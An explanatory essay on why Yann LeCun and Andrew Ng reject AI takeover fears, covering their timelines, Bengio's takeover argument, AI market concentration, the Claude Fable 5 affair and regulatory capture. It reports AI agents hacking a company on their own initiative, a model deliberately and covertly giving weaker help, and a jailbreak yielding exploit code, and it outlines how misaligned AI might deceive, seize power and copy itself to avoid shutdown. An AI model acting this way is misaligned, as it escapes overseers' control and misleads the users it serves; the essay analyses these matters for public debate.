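# What skeptics of AI takeover warned of instead: misuse, monopoly and regulatory capture

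## Who are these skeptics, and what argument do they reject?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humanity survives. Some of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, consider it a serious danger. Others dismiss it as science fiction. The two best-known skeptics are Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, an early and influential neural network research group.

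Neither man thinks AI is harmless. They warn of misuse, which is people deliberately using AI to do harm, though LeCun considers even that danger overstated. They worry more, LeCun especially, about concentration of power, in which a few firms or governments control AI and whatever comes to depend on it. Both also suspect that talk of takeover leads to regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it governs at the public's expense. Their remedy is open weights, which means developers release the numbers a model learns in training so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

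### Two careers

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. Currin (2024) recalls in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* that LeCun had drawn wide attention as early as 1989 with a system that read handwritten digits. He is now the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

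LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He said that his low opinion of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had made him unpopular at Meta (Kahn, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, 2026). AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), so he has a commercial stake in being right that LLM makers are taking the wrong approach.

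In 2010, Ng, then a Stanford professor, urged Google's leaders to train neural networks with vast amounts of data and computing power. He suggested that this could lead to human-level AI, an eccentric claim at the time, according to TIME's *Andrew Ng*. He later co-founded Google Brain and the course company Coursera, and served as chief scientist of the Chinese technology firm Baidu. He now heads DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build with AI, and AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. Both businesses do better when strong models are cheap, rules are light and newcomers believe there is still work for them.

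These interests are a reason to check what the two men say but not to reject it. The executives who warn of takeover also have a financial stake in the outcome.

### When LeCun expects human-level AI

In this debate, a timeline is a person's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a phrase LeCun dislikes because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. His statements from 2023 to 2025, read in order, show something less dramatic than the shortening of his timeline that seemed to take place.

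In December 2023, LeCun wrote that human-level AI was coming "clearly not in the next 5 years". DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) contrasted this with a forecast of five years from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. LeCun expected machines as clever as a cat or a dog to come first. He ruled out human-level AI before the end of 2028 but did not give a date by which he expected it.

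LeCun was still calling near-term AGI forecasts premature in the autumn of 2024. Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal article, compares his view with those of Elon Musk, who thought AGI might come by 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had spoken of "a few thousand days". That October, LeCun told an audience at Columbia University that machines could reach human-level intelligence, a goal he has never argued is impossible.

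At the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session in January 2025, he predicted a new "paradigm for AI architectures" within three to five years. He meant systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, all of which he thinks human-level AI requires. Even a successful new design would be only a first step toward human-level AI.

LeCun made his most hopeful statement in July 2025, in a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said machines that match or surpass people in nearly every domain might arrive "fairly soon, possibly within the next decade". But five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "being on a good path" to that goal. He said it could be ten years and was "probably more", because the work is almost always harder than people expect. Digital Watch's summary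 reports this as human-level AI within 5 to 10 years, which is much firmer than what he said.

In February 2026 an interviewer in India asked him whether humanity was on the way to creating the smartest mind it has ever known, and whether this would happen in our lifetime. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) records his answer: "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine." That sounds more distant than what he had said before, but the smartest mind ever is a higher bar than human-level AI, so this answer alone does not prove that he had changed his estimate. His lecture at Brown University on April 1 is a better comparison, because he repeated almost word for word what he had said nine months earlier. At the very best, he said, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

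Then on June 23, he told a United Nations meeting that human-level intelligence would not come "over the next two or three years" and would take "much longer". Belshaw (2026), *On the importance of Open Source AI*, includes the transcript, and Richardson (2026), *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, gives the date.

So LeCun's timeline did not shorten in any lasting way. His earliest date has slipped from the end of 2028 to some time after the spring of 2031. For a while in 2025, mostly his tone changed. Others in the field have shortened their timelines. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who is not one of the skeptics, told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years off, close to what LeCun had said the previous summer. By October, Hassabis had cut that to two or three years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*).

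LeCun is skeptical because he thinks training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out the calculation he gave in a recent interview. A typical LLM learns from about 20 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, and 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone.

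The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear what it proves, because a byte of vision and a byte of text do not teach equally much. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before. The conclusion also covers only systems that learn from text. Developers could still add video, memory and planning to existing models, as LeCun knows. When Thompson pressed him on whether LLMs would ever reach human level, he replied that "something will get there" and that people would by then no longer call it an LLM, but the name has little bearing on whether very capable AI is coming.

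### Ng's timeline

Ng, by contrast, has not shortened his timeline. He wrote in The Batch (November 2025), the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can do was "still decades away or longer". As evidence, he said he would not trust one of the best LLMs, on its own, to prioritize his calendar, screen résumés or choose his lunch. One of his teams had built a decent résumé screener, but it took a lot of customization. He was answering an eighteen-year-old who feared that AI would leave no meaningful work by the time he graduated. In the same letter, Ng complained that hype was scaring investors away from startups that build on other companies' models.

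Ng gave Fast Company the same answer in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. In September 2026, he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" but offered no new date. Constantin (2026) writes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that his wording had barely changed in three years.

Ng disagrees with people who have short timelines partly because his definition is very demanding. It requires a system to handle any intellectual task, including learning to drive. A system could fall short for decades because it drives badly or learns slowly on the job, but during that time it might write software, run companies and break into computer networks better than any person.

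Recent AI progress also counts against long timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best track record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were on the whole a little too optimistic. Todd is hardly a neutral scorer, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, though he marks his own forecasts down as too slow. The results weaken the rule of thumb LeCun has relied on, that AI always turns out harder than people thought, but 18 months of underestimates can't be used to predict when a machine will understand the physical world.

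### The argument for takeover

Bengio put the case to a US Senate forum in December 2023. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, does not number his steps, but they separate into four premises:

1. People will build very capable AI: systems that match or surpass humans in most intellectual work and that plan and act on their own.
2. The goals of these systems may differ from what their developers and users intended. This is misalignment.
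3. Such goals give a system reason to gain power and to resist correction.
4. People may fail to stop it.

If all four hold, AI systems may end up in lasting control of humanity's future. The argument is that this could happen, not that it will. Bengio claimed that catastrophe is "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

He supported the first premise by citing the speed of recent progress. The most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten, but four years later, larger systems built on the same technology were writing software.

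He gave three ways the second could come true. First, somebody might instruct a powerful system to put its own survival first. Second, developers might fail to instill the goals they wanted, since nobody knows how to do this reliably. Researchers had found, for example, a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer questions it was supposed to refuse. Third, a model might come to treat reward itself as the goal, which would give it a motive to take control of the reward away from its operators. Nobody can write human morality down as a formula, so developers reward a model for behavior they like and penalize it for behavior they dislike, but they cannot check which goals it picks up in the process.

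The third premise doesn't assume a malicious machine. A system can achieve little once someone switches it off, and money, computers and allies help with nearly every goal. Bengio therefore expected a capable system with the wrong goals to win people's trust, acquire resources, deceive, and copy itself around the world like a computer worm so that nobody could shut it down.

The obvious objection to the fourth is that people could shut the system down. Bengio answered that developers might not want to if it was earning them enough. He also described a slower route without a rebellion, in which organizations hand one decision after another to AI because it is faster and cheaper and because their competitors are doing the same, until few people can overrule it.

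He admitted in 2023 that people can be only so confident about a danger nobody has reproduced in the laboratory. There is more evidence now. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, on their own initiative, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the cause was badly designed containment.

A skeptic can dispute any of the argument's four premises, and because each is uncertain, the conclusion is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 6 percent chance. That is still far too high to ignore when the outcome is permanent.

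### Why the date matters

LeCun accepts the first premise. In July 2025 he said he had "no doubt" that machines would one day match or surpass human intelligence in pretty much all domains. Bengio, in his statement, counts LeCun among the three Turing laureates who put AGI between a few years and a few decades away. LeCun's timeline is therefore his estimate of when the other premises will start to matter.

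Yet LeCun has used it as a reason not to hurry. When a departing OpenAI researcher said in May 2024 that people urgently needed to learn how to control machines much smarter than themselves, he replied that they first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He also agreed with Thompson that his optimism came partly from his belief that LLMs will never become all-powerful. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He may well be right about present AI, but the takeover argument is about later systems.

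Bengio argues for acting early because safety methods take time to invent and more time to put into use, and they need to be ready before the machines are. If a reliable way of controlling very capable AI is fifteen years off, the world can wait and see if human-level AI is thirty years away, but is already late if it is ten years away. LeCun conceded in the conversation with Thompson that designing objectives and guardrails to keep AI from doing dangerous things is "not a solved problem". His own timeline, "possibly within the next decade", leaves less time to solve it than his manner suggests.

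Ng's timeline is longer, but not long enough to explain his confidence. Constantin reports that Ng told a Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century. The number may be so low partly because extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover. But a century is several times longer than "decades away." If human-level AI does arrive in that time, and takeover always leads to extinction, the other three premises would each have to be about half a percent likely to produce a number that small. To justify his estimate, Ng also needs a reason to think that the machines will have the right goals, won't seek power, or will be easy to stop.

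The skeptics' own worries do not set them apart from Bengio, because he shares them. In the same Senate statement, he warns of terrorists with access to powerful models, and of a single organization that keeps control of its AI and uses it to dominate everyone else. The takeover argument itself includes a case of misuse, in which a person tells a machine to protect itself at all costs. Bengio disagrees with LeCun and Ng about the remedy. He thought that publishing the weights of the most capable models could make both misuse and loss of control more likely, and he wanted a regulator to decide on their release, "not the CEO of a company".

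## Why do they fear a few closed firms more than a rogue AI?

LeCun has warned since at least 2023 that a few companies could control AI. In a tweet aimed at Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he called their doomsday scenarios "preposterous". He said the real disaster would be a handful of American and Chinese firms taking control of AI platforms, which he expected if governments regulated open-source AI. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

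### The information diet

LeCun gave the full argument in his June 2026 talk at the United Nations, which Belshaw transcribes. He starts by observing that people already ask AI assistants questions they would once have taken to a library or a primary source. He expects this to go much further once assistants are built into smart glasses and can take in whatever their users see and hear. He predicts that nearly everything a person learns about the world, which he calls their information diet, will then come through AI.

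He adds that "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system", and that a handful of firms in the United States and China own the systems most people use. Those firms' biases will therefore shape the languages, interests, values and political opinions of everybody else. He considers this very dangerous for democracy.

Every assistant has biases, since somebody has to choose what a model learns from and how it handles a contested question. LeCun argues that newspapers are biased too, but that a press informs people well when it has many papers that disagree, and he wants the same variety among assistants. The comparison may understate his worry, because a slant is harder to notice in an assistant. Anyone can buy two newspapers and see how they differ, but an assistant answers each user in private. In the talk, though, he offered no evidence that assistants have so far narrowed anyone's opinions,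 and his conclusion depends on people trusting one assistant and rarely checking it against anything else.

LeCun also compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the use of the printing press in the fifteenth century to control what people could read. He called it "medieval obscurantism". The comparison works well enough for a machine that stores and repeats knowledge, which is most of what he thinks LLMs do. But in the same talk he said LLMs can invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics. The security worry is about coding, because a model that is good enough at it can, unlike a book, find a flaw in a bank's software and write the program that exploits it.

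LeCun also believes that open platforms will win anyway. In the late 1990s, anyone who wanted to run a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from firms such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap hardware running open-source software had replaced them. He told the UN that the same change is "inevitable" in AI. If he is right, closed firms will not control the world's information diet for long unless governments ban their open competitors. So he largely trusts the market, and his main fear is what regulators might do to it.

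### Project Tapestry

Most countries cannot afford to build a competitive LLM alone, so LeCun wants them to build one together. He had pitched the idea for almost three years, including to Meta's leadership, where it "didn't quite fly". In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched the effort as Project Tapestry, with LeCun as chief science advisor.

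AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes how the shared training would work. Every participant starts with a copy of the same base model and trains it further on its own computers with its own data. It sends back only the resulting changes to the model's weights, not the data. Maintainers review the changes, combine them into an improved base model and send it out for the next round. Participants can also keep a private version and adapt it to local languages and laws. Christopher Nguyễn of the AI company Aitomatic, who helped organize the workshop, calls the principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody who joins should lose access because someone else changed their business model.

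LeCun told the UN that a planning workshop in Paris that May drew participants from the EU, Switzerland, Britain, the United Arab Emirates, India, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Japan and Korea, along with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The group doing the work is smaller. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) lists BharatGen, India's publicly funded effort to build its own models, two universities (Monash in Australia and Stony Brook in New York), and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Common Crawl, which collects web data, joined for the next stage with OpenMined and the GSMA. None of these organizations builds frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

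The first results came out on September 1. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving any training data, and when one site dropped off the network, the others carried on. The AI Alliance also reported problems. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had better hardware than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates, which is a drawback for a project meant to give poorly equipped countries a say.

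The most troubling result is that further training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. LeCun's remedy depends on people being able to turn a common model into assistants that really differ, and so far Tapestry has mostly changed the model's survey answers.

The AI Alliance holds that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", because people will use whichever system is best. Tapestry is far from meeting that standard. It plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale attempt would begin in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project finds enough money, data and computing power.

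### Ng and the owner of the platform

Ng worries more about what people can build than about what they read. A startup that builds its product on another company's model needs that company's continued permission. The owner can raise the price, change the rules, cut the startup off, or quietly give it a worse model than everyone else gets. Ng thinks platforms succeed when builders can count on them, and he wants open alternatives so that nobody has to depend on a single owner.

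In June 2026 he compared Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to a Microsoft that forbade people to use its tools to write competing software, or a Google that forbade them to research rival search engines. He also pointed out that Anthropic owes its existence to research others gave away. His old team at Google Brain had openly published the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

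The release of a model called Claude Fable 5 angered him. It is the best test so far of what he and LeCun both fear, partly because a government soon took more drastic action than the company had.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. On June 9 it released two successors built on a single underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with much stronger safeguards. When a user asked for help with hacking or certain kinds of biology, Fable openly passed the request to a weaker model.

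Anthropic treated requests for help in building frontier LLMs differently. It wrote in Fable's system card, a document on the model's capabilities and safety, that the model would give deliberately weaker help with such work and that this would "not be visible to the user". Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes the passage. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or fine-tuning a small part of its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

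Safety researchers and open-source developers both reacted furiously, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes some of the responses. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy of "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. In what may be the best objection, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own frontier research while holding everyone else back, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

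Within about a day, Anthropic apologized and said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, the same weaker model that handled blocked hacking and biology requests, but it kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wished Anthropic had dropped these refusals entirely.

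At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order used export controls, which limit which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

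The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

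That makes the order look excessive, but the government had a case. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the model posed the danger Anthropic had already described. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, researchers at the AI Security Institute got past Fable's safeguards in a few hours, and within days came close to a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help.

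On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after it disappeared. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. The government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, for restraint too. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

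### What the firm could do and what the government could do

The hidden limits matter more to LeCun's argument than the shutdown does. They show that a company can make a model give selected people worse answers on a selected subject without telling them. Anthropic aimed this at a narrow kind of engineering work, and nobody has shown that it did the same with politics. But a firm that wanted to bias answers about an election could try similar methods. The public found out about Fable's hidden limits only because Anthropic had published its plan, and a less candid firm might have kept quiet.

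Users had enough leverage to end the secrecy almost at once. Customers also disliked Anthropic's new rule of keeping all Fable data for 30 days, and by September it had introduced a system that gave businesses their privacy back, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes. But users made no progress on the main question of whether Anthropic should decide who may use its best model for AI research. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert was less impressed by the reversal than by a company's ability to treat its users this way and still lead the market, which he called "a very real sign of concentration of power". Lambert builds open models and had expected Anthropic to restrict researchers eventually, but the silent manipulation damaged his trust more than an open restriction would have.

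Transformer argues that whether Anthropic was sincere is the wrong question, since a company that sincerely feared an AI race might well do the same thing as one that wanted to crush its rivals. The important question is who gets to decide, because even a well-meaning firm would hold a power that nobody had given it.

The government's power was far greater. It cut off hundreds of millions of people from a leading model with one letter and no public process, though most of them had nothing to do with the dispute. Users who dislike Anthropic's rules can go to OpenAI, but the US government has authority over both companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

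Ng called the government's move the greater demonstration of power, and predicted that other countries would now invest in alternatives, as China had done with computer chips when the United States restricted its supply. He has an interest in the matter. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from his own company, discloses that he sits on the board of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and whose researchers set off the affair. LeCun, a prominent critic of closed firms, defended the public's access to a closed firm's model when he attacked the ban at a trade fair in Paris. He again invoked the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*.

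Open weights would have protected foreign users from the shutdown, because no government can recall a file that people have already downloaded, but Washington could still have forbidden the release. The affair also weakens the idea that AI firms are growing too strong for governments to control, since a government stopped one of the strongest in an evening and the firm made concessions.

### How concentrated is the industry?

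LeCun is right that the leading developers are few and are based in two countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five of them, all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading firms in China.

Revenue is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* cites an estimate that the generative AI industry had annualized revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026, and judges that OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the frontier market. In late 2025, each of the other companies that mainly develop models, including the Chinese labs, had annualized revenue of less than $1 billion. These comparisons are rough because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only its own share.

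Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies like these, so concerns about dependence apply to the hardware owners as well as the labs. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that the top labs leave a great deal of computing power to others, so there is some for a well-funded newcomer to rent.

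A challenger would need to be very well funded. AlgeriaTech's *Two Companies, $44 Billion, and the Future of Enterprise AI* puts Anthropic's planned spending on model training in 2026 at $12 billion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was expected to raise $7.4 billion in its first round of outside funding, which would not cover that one year of training. Still, investors are backing challengers. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, was seeking money in June at a valuation of $30 billion, up from about $4 billion in December.

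The leading firms are not secure either. AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled* reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on AI rose from 24 to 40 percent in a year while OpenAI's fell. In June OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win customers back. In September Anthropic cut by 75 percent the price of having Claude reuse material it had already processed, though Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that its basic prices stayed the same. Epoch estimates that in October open models were only about six to seven months behind closed ones at cybersecurity.

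Low prices don't prove that competition is healthy. Stratechery cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys about $8,000 worth of Claude use, and says the labs are probably subsidizing their users partly to collect data that improves their models. A small rival can't afford such subsidies. But Stratechery also says open models, mostly Chinese, could turn the labs' product into a commodity before the labs recover their costs. The labs therefore sound more like two very large firms afraid of each other and of being copied than like a secure monopoly.

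These figures support Ng's worry better than LeCun's. Someone building a product on a frontier model has few suppliers to choose from, and the two biggest take most of the money. But the figures don't measure how much these firms influence people's information diet, which is LeCun's concern. Businesses provide roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, much of it for writing code, which has little effect on anyone's politics. Testing LeCun's claim would require data on whose assistants answer the public's questions, how much their answers differ, and how often people check those answers.

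### Is this the same kind of harm as a takeover?

In the world LeCun fears, the people who run a few companies hold the power. They need employees, customers, electricity and the protection of courts, and they quarrel, retire and die. A government can order them to switch off their product, as Washington did in June, and they will. In an AI takeover, AI systems would hold the power and nobody could have them switched off.

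The harms also differ in how easily people could undo them. A takeover is lasting by definition, whereas Anthropic dropped its secrecy in about a day and the government lifted its ban in under three weeks. A culture that has spent a generation learning about itself from foreign assistants would take far longer to recover, and a language that children have stopped speaking may not come back at all. Those losses would be serious, but people would still be free to notice them and build something else, which is what Tapestry is for.

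In a much worse form of concentrated power, a small group uses very capable AI to take permanent control of a country or the world. Its victims might be no better off than under a rogue AI. But this would require AI far more capable than the systems LeCun described to the UN as "not very smart". If he is right, owning those systems brings money and influence over what people read, but not permanent rule. AI capable enough to give its owners permanent rule may also be capable enough to escape their control, which is the danger Bengio describes. The worst version of the monopoly argument therefore depends on the first premise of the takeover argument, that people will build very capable AI.

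LeCun puts closed firms first mainly because he thinks a takeover is so unlikely, and the information-diet argument doesn't support that estimate. Someone who put the chance at one in ten could agree with him about the press, sign up for Tapestry, and still worry more about rogue AI. But they would have to face the problem that reducing one danger can worsen the other, and Fable is a concrete example. Anthropic said it restricted AI research to avoid speeding up other developers with weaker safeguards. If that worked, it would also leave more of the research and power with Anthropic.

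## How are takeover warnings supposed to produce regulatory capture, and what would that prove?

In late October 2023, shortly before governments and companies met in Britain for an AI summit, LeCun and Ng both accused AI companies of exploiting the fear of extinction.

In an October 29 post reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He also said Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. The Decoder includes Russell among the scientists he was criticizing. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said people should start discussing how to control very capable AI well before it arrives.

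Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Ng named no one, but another Business Insider article notes that Altman had signed a statement in May comparing the risks of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Hassabis and Amodei had signed it too. 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder Tech Giants Are Lying About Danger of AI* reports that Ng was particularly worried that governments would require developers to get a license, which he said "would crush innovation".

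Ng gave the fullest version of this argument that December in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he listed who gains from exaggerating the dangers of AI. Large companies gain from licensing and heavy reporting duties, which "pull up the ladder" so that newcomers can't enter the market. Nonprofits raise money to fight "the phantoms they conjured". Individuals win attention and speaking fees. Ng allowed that some of the people spreading these fears are sincere. He did not show that any particular company, charity or scientist had acted on such an incentive, and his list is broad enough to cover almost anyone who speaks up.

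### The accusation three years later

Others were making the same accusation by July 2026, when Anthropic declined to sign an open letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open weights. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, said the company was using safety to defend its business model. Amodei replied that he did not want to ban open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

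Ng renewed his accusation on Bloomberg TV in September. He said the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing it again. The latest wave began on September 8, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views. Ng saw a campaign, but Constantin writes that The Next Web's reporting found people imitating one another rather than coordinating. Coxon did get attention, which Ng lists as an incentive, but it seems unlikely that he was lobbying for a company he had just quit and accused of endangering everyone.

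LeCun returned to the subject on November 22, in reply to a video of Amodei testifying to the Senate in July 2023. He wrote that ever since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", which would leave Amodei in control. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes the post and notes that Anthropic has money at stake, since it had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public and loses a customer when a business adopts an open model.

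OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, when Amodei was vice president of research. It at first released only a reduced version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) recalls that New Scientist called those fears exaggerated the next day. Researchers at Cornell later scored the models' text for credibility. The full model got 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size that was already public got 6.72, so holding back the full model achieved little. But the episode is weak evidence of a plan to outlaw open models, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no product to protect, and it published the full model nine months later.

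LeCun's account of Amodei has also changed from one month to the next. In October he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that the warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings. In November LeCun called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to Anthropic's founders, "a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself", which also describes sincere believers. His two accounts can be reconciled if Amodei honestly fears the technology and therefore wants to be in charge of it himself. Many people would find that alarming, but it is a different accusation from inventing a danger for profit.

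### How a rule can protect the companies it governs

In the classic theory of capture, set out in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run for the industry's benefit. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) retells an example from Gurley, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Tropos Networks. Tropos's equipment could provide free wireless internet across a city center, and hundreds of mayors were interested. When Philadelphia took up the idea, Verizon and Comcast lobbied for bills in the Pennsylvania legislature that would protect them from newcomers like Tropos. Similar rules soon spread to other states. Gurley is hardly neutral, since he had money in Tropos, and Mollman points out that investors in AI startups gain when regulators leave those startups alone.

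Stigler's theory doesn't require anyone to be frightened, but in 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why a moral cause helps. His example was the American laws that banned selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while the bootleggers profited, and the two groups never had to meet. LeCun casts Hinton and Bengio as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers.

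Steven Salop and David Scheffman, also writing in 1983, showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs by more. A company may therefore have reason to ask for rules that it has to obey itself. Fixed costs suit this purpose very well because they take a larger share of a smaller rival's revenue. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $2 million a year on tests, audits and reports. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for a company with $10 million, which may well be more than the smaller company's entire profit.

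A threshold can reverse that result. If the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays 0.02 percent of its revenue, so the rule slightly favors the newcomer. A company that grows past the threshold has to pay the $2 million, but that is at most 0.4 percent of its revenue.

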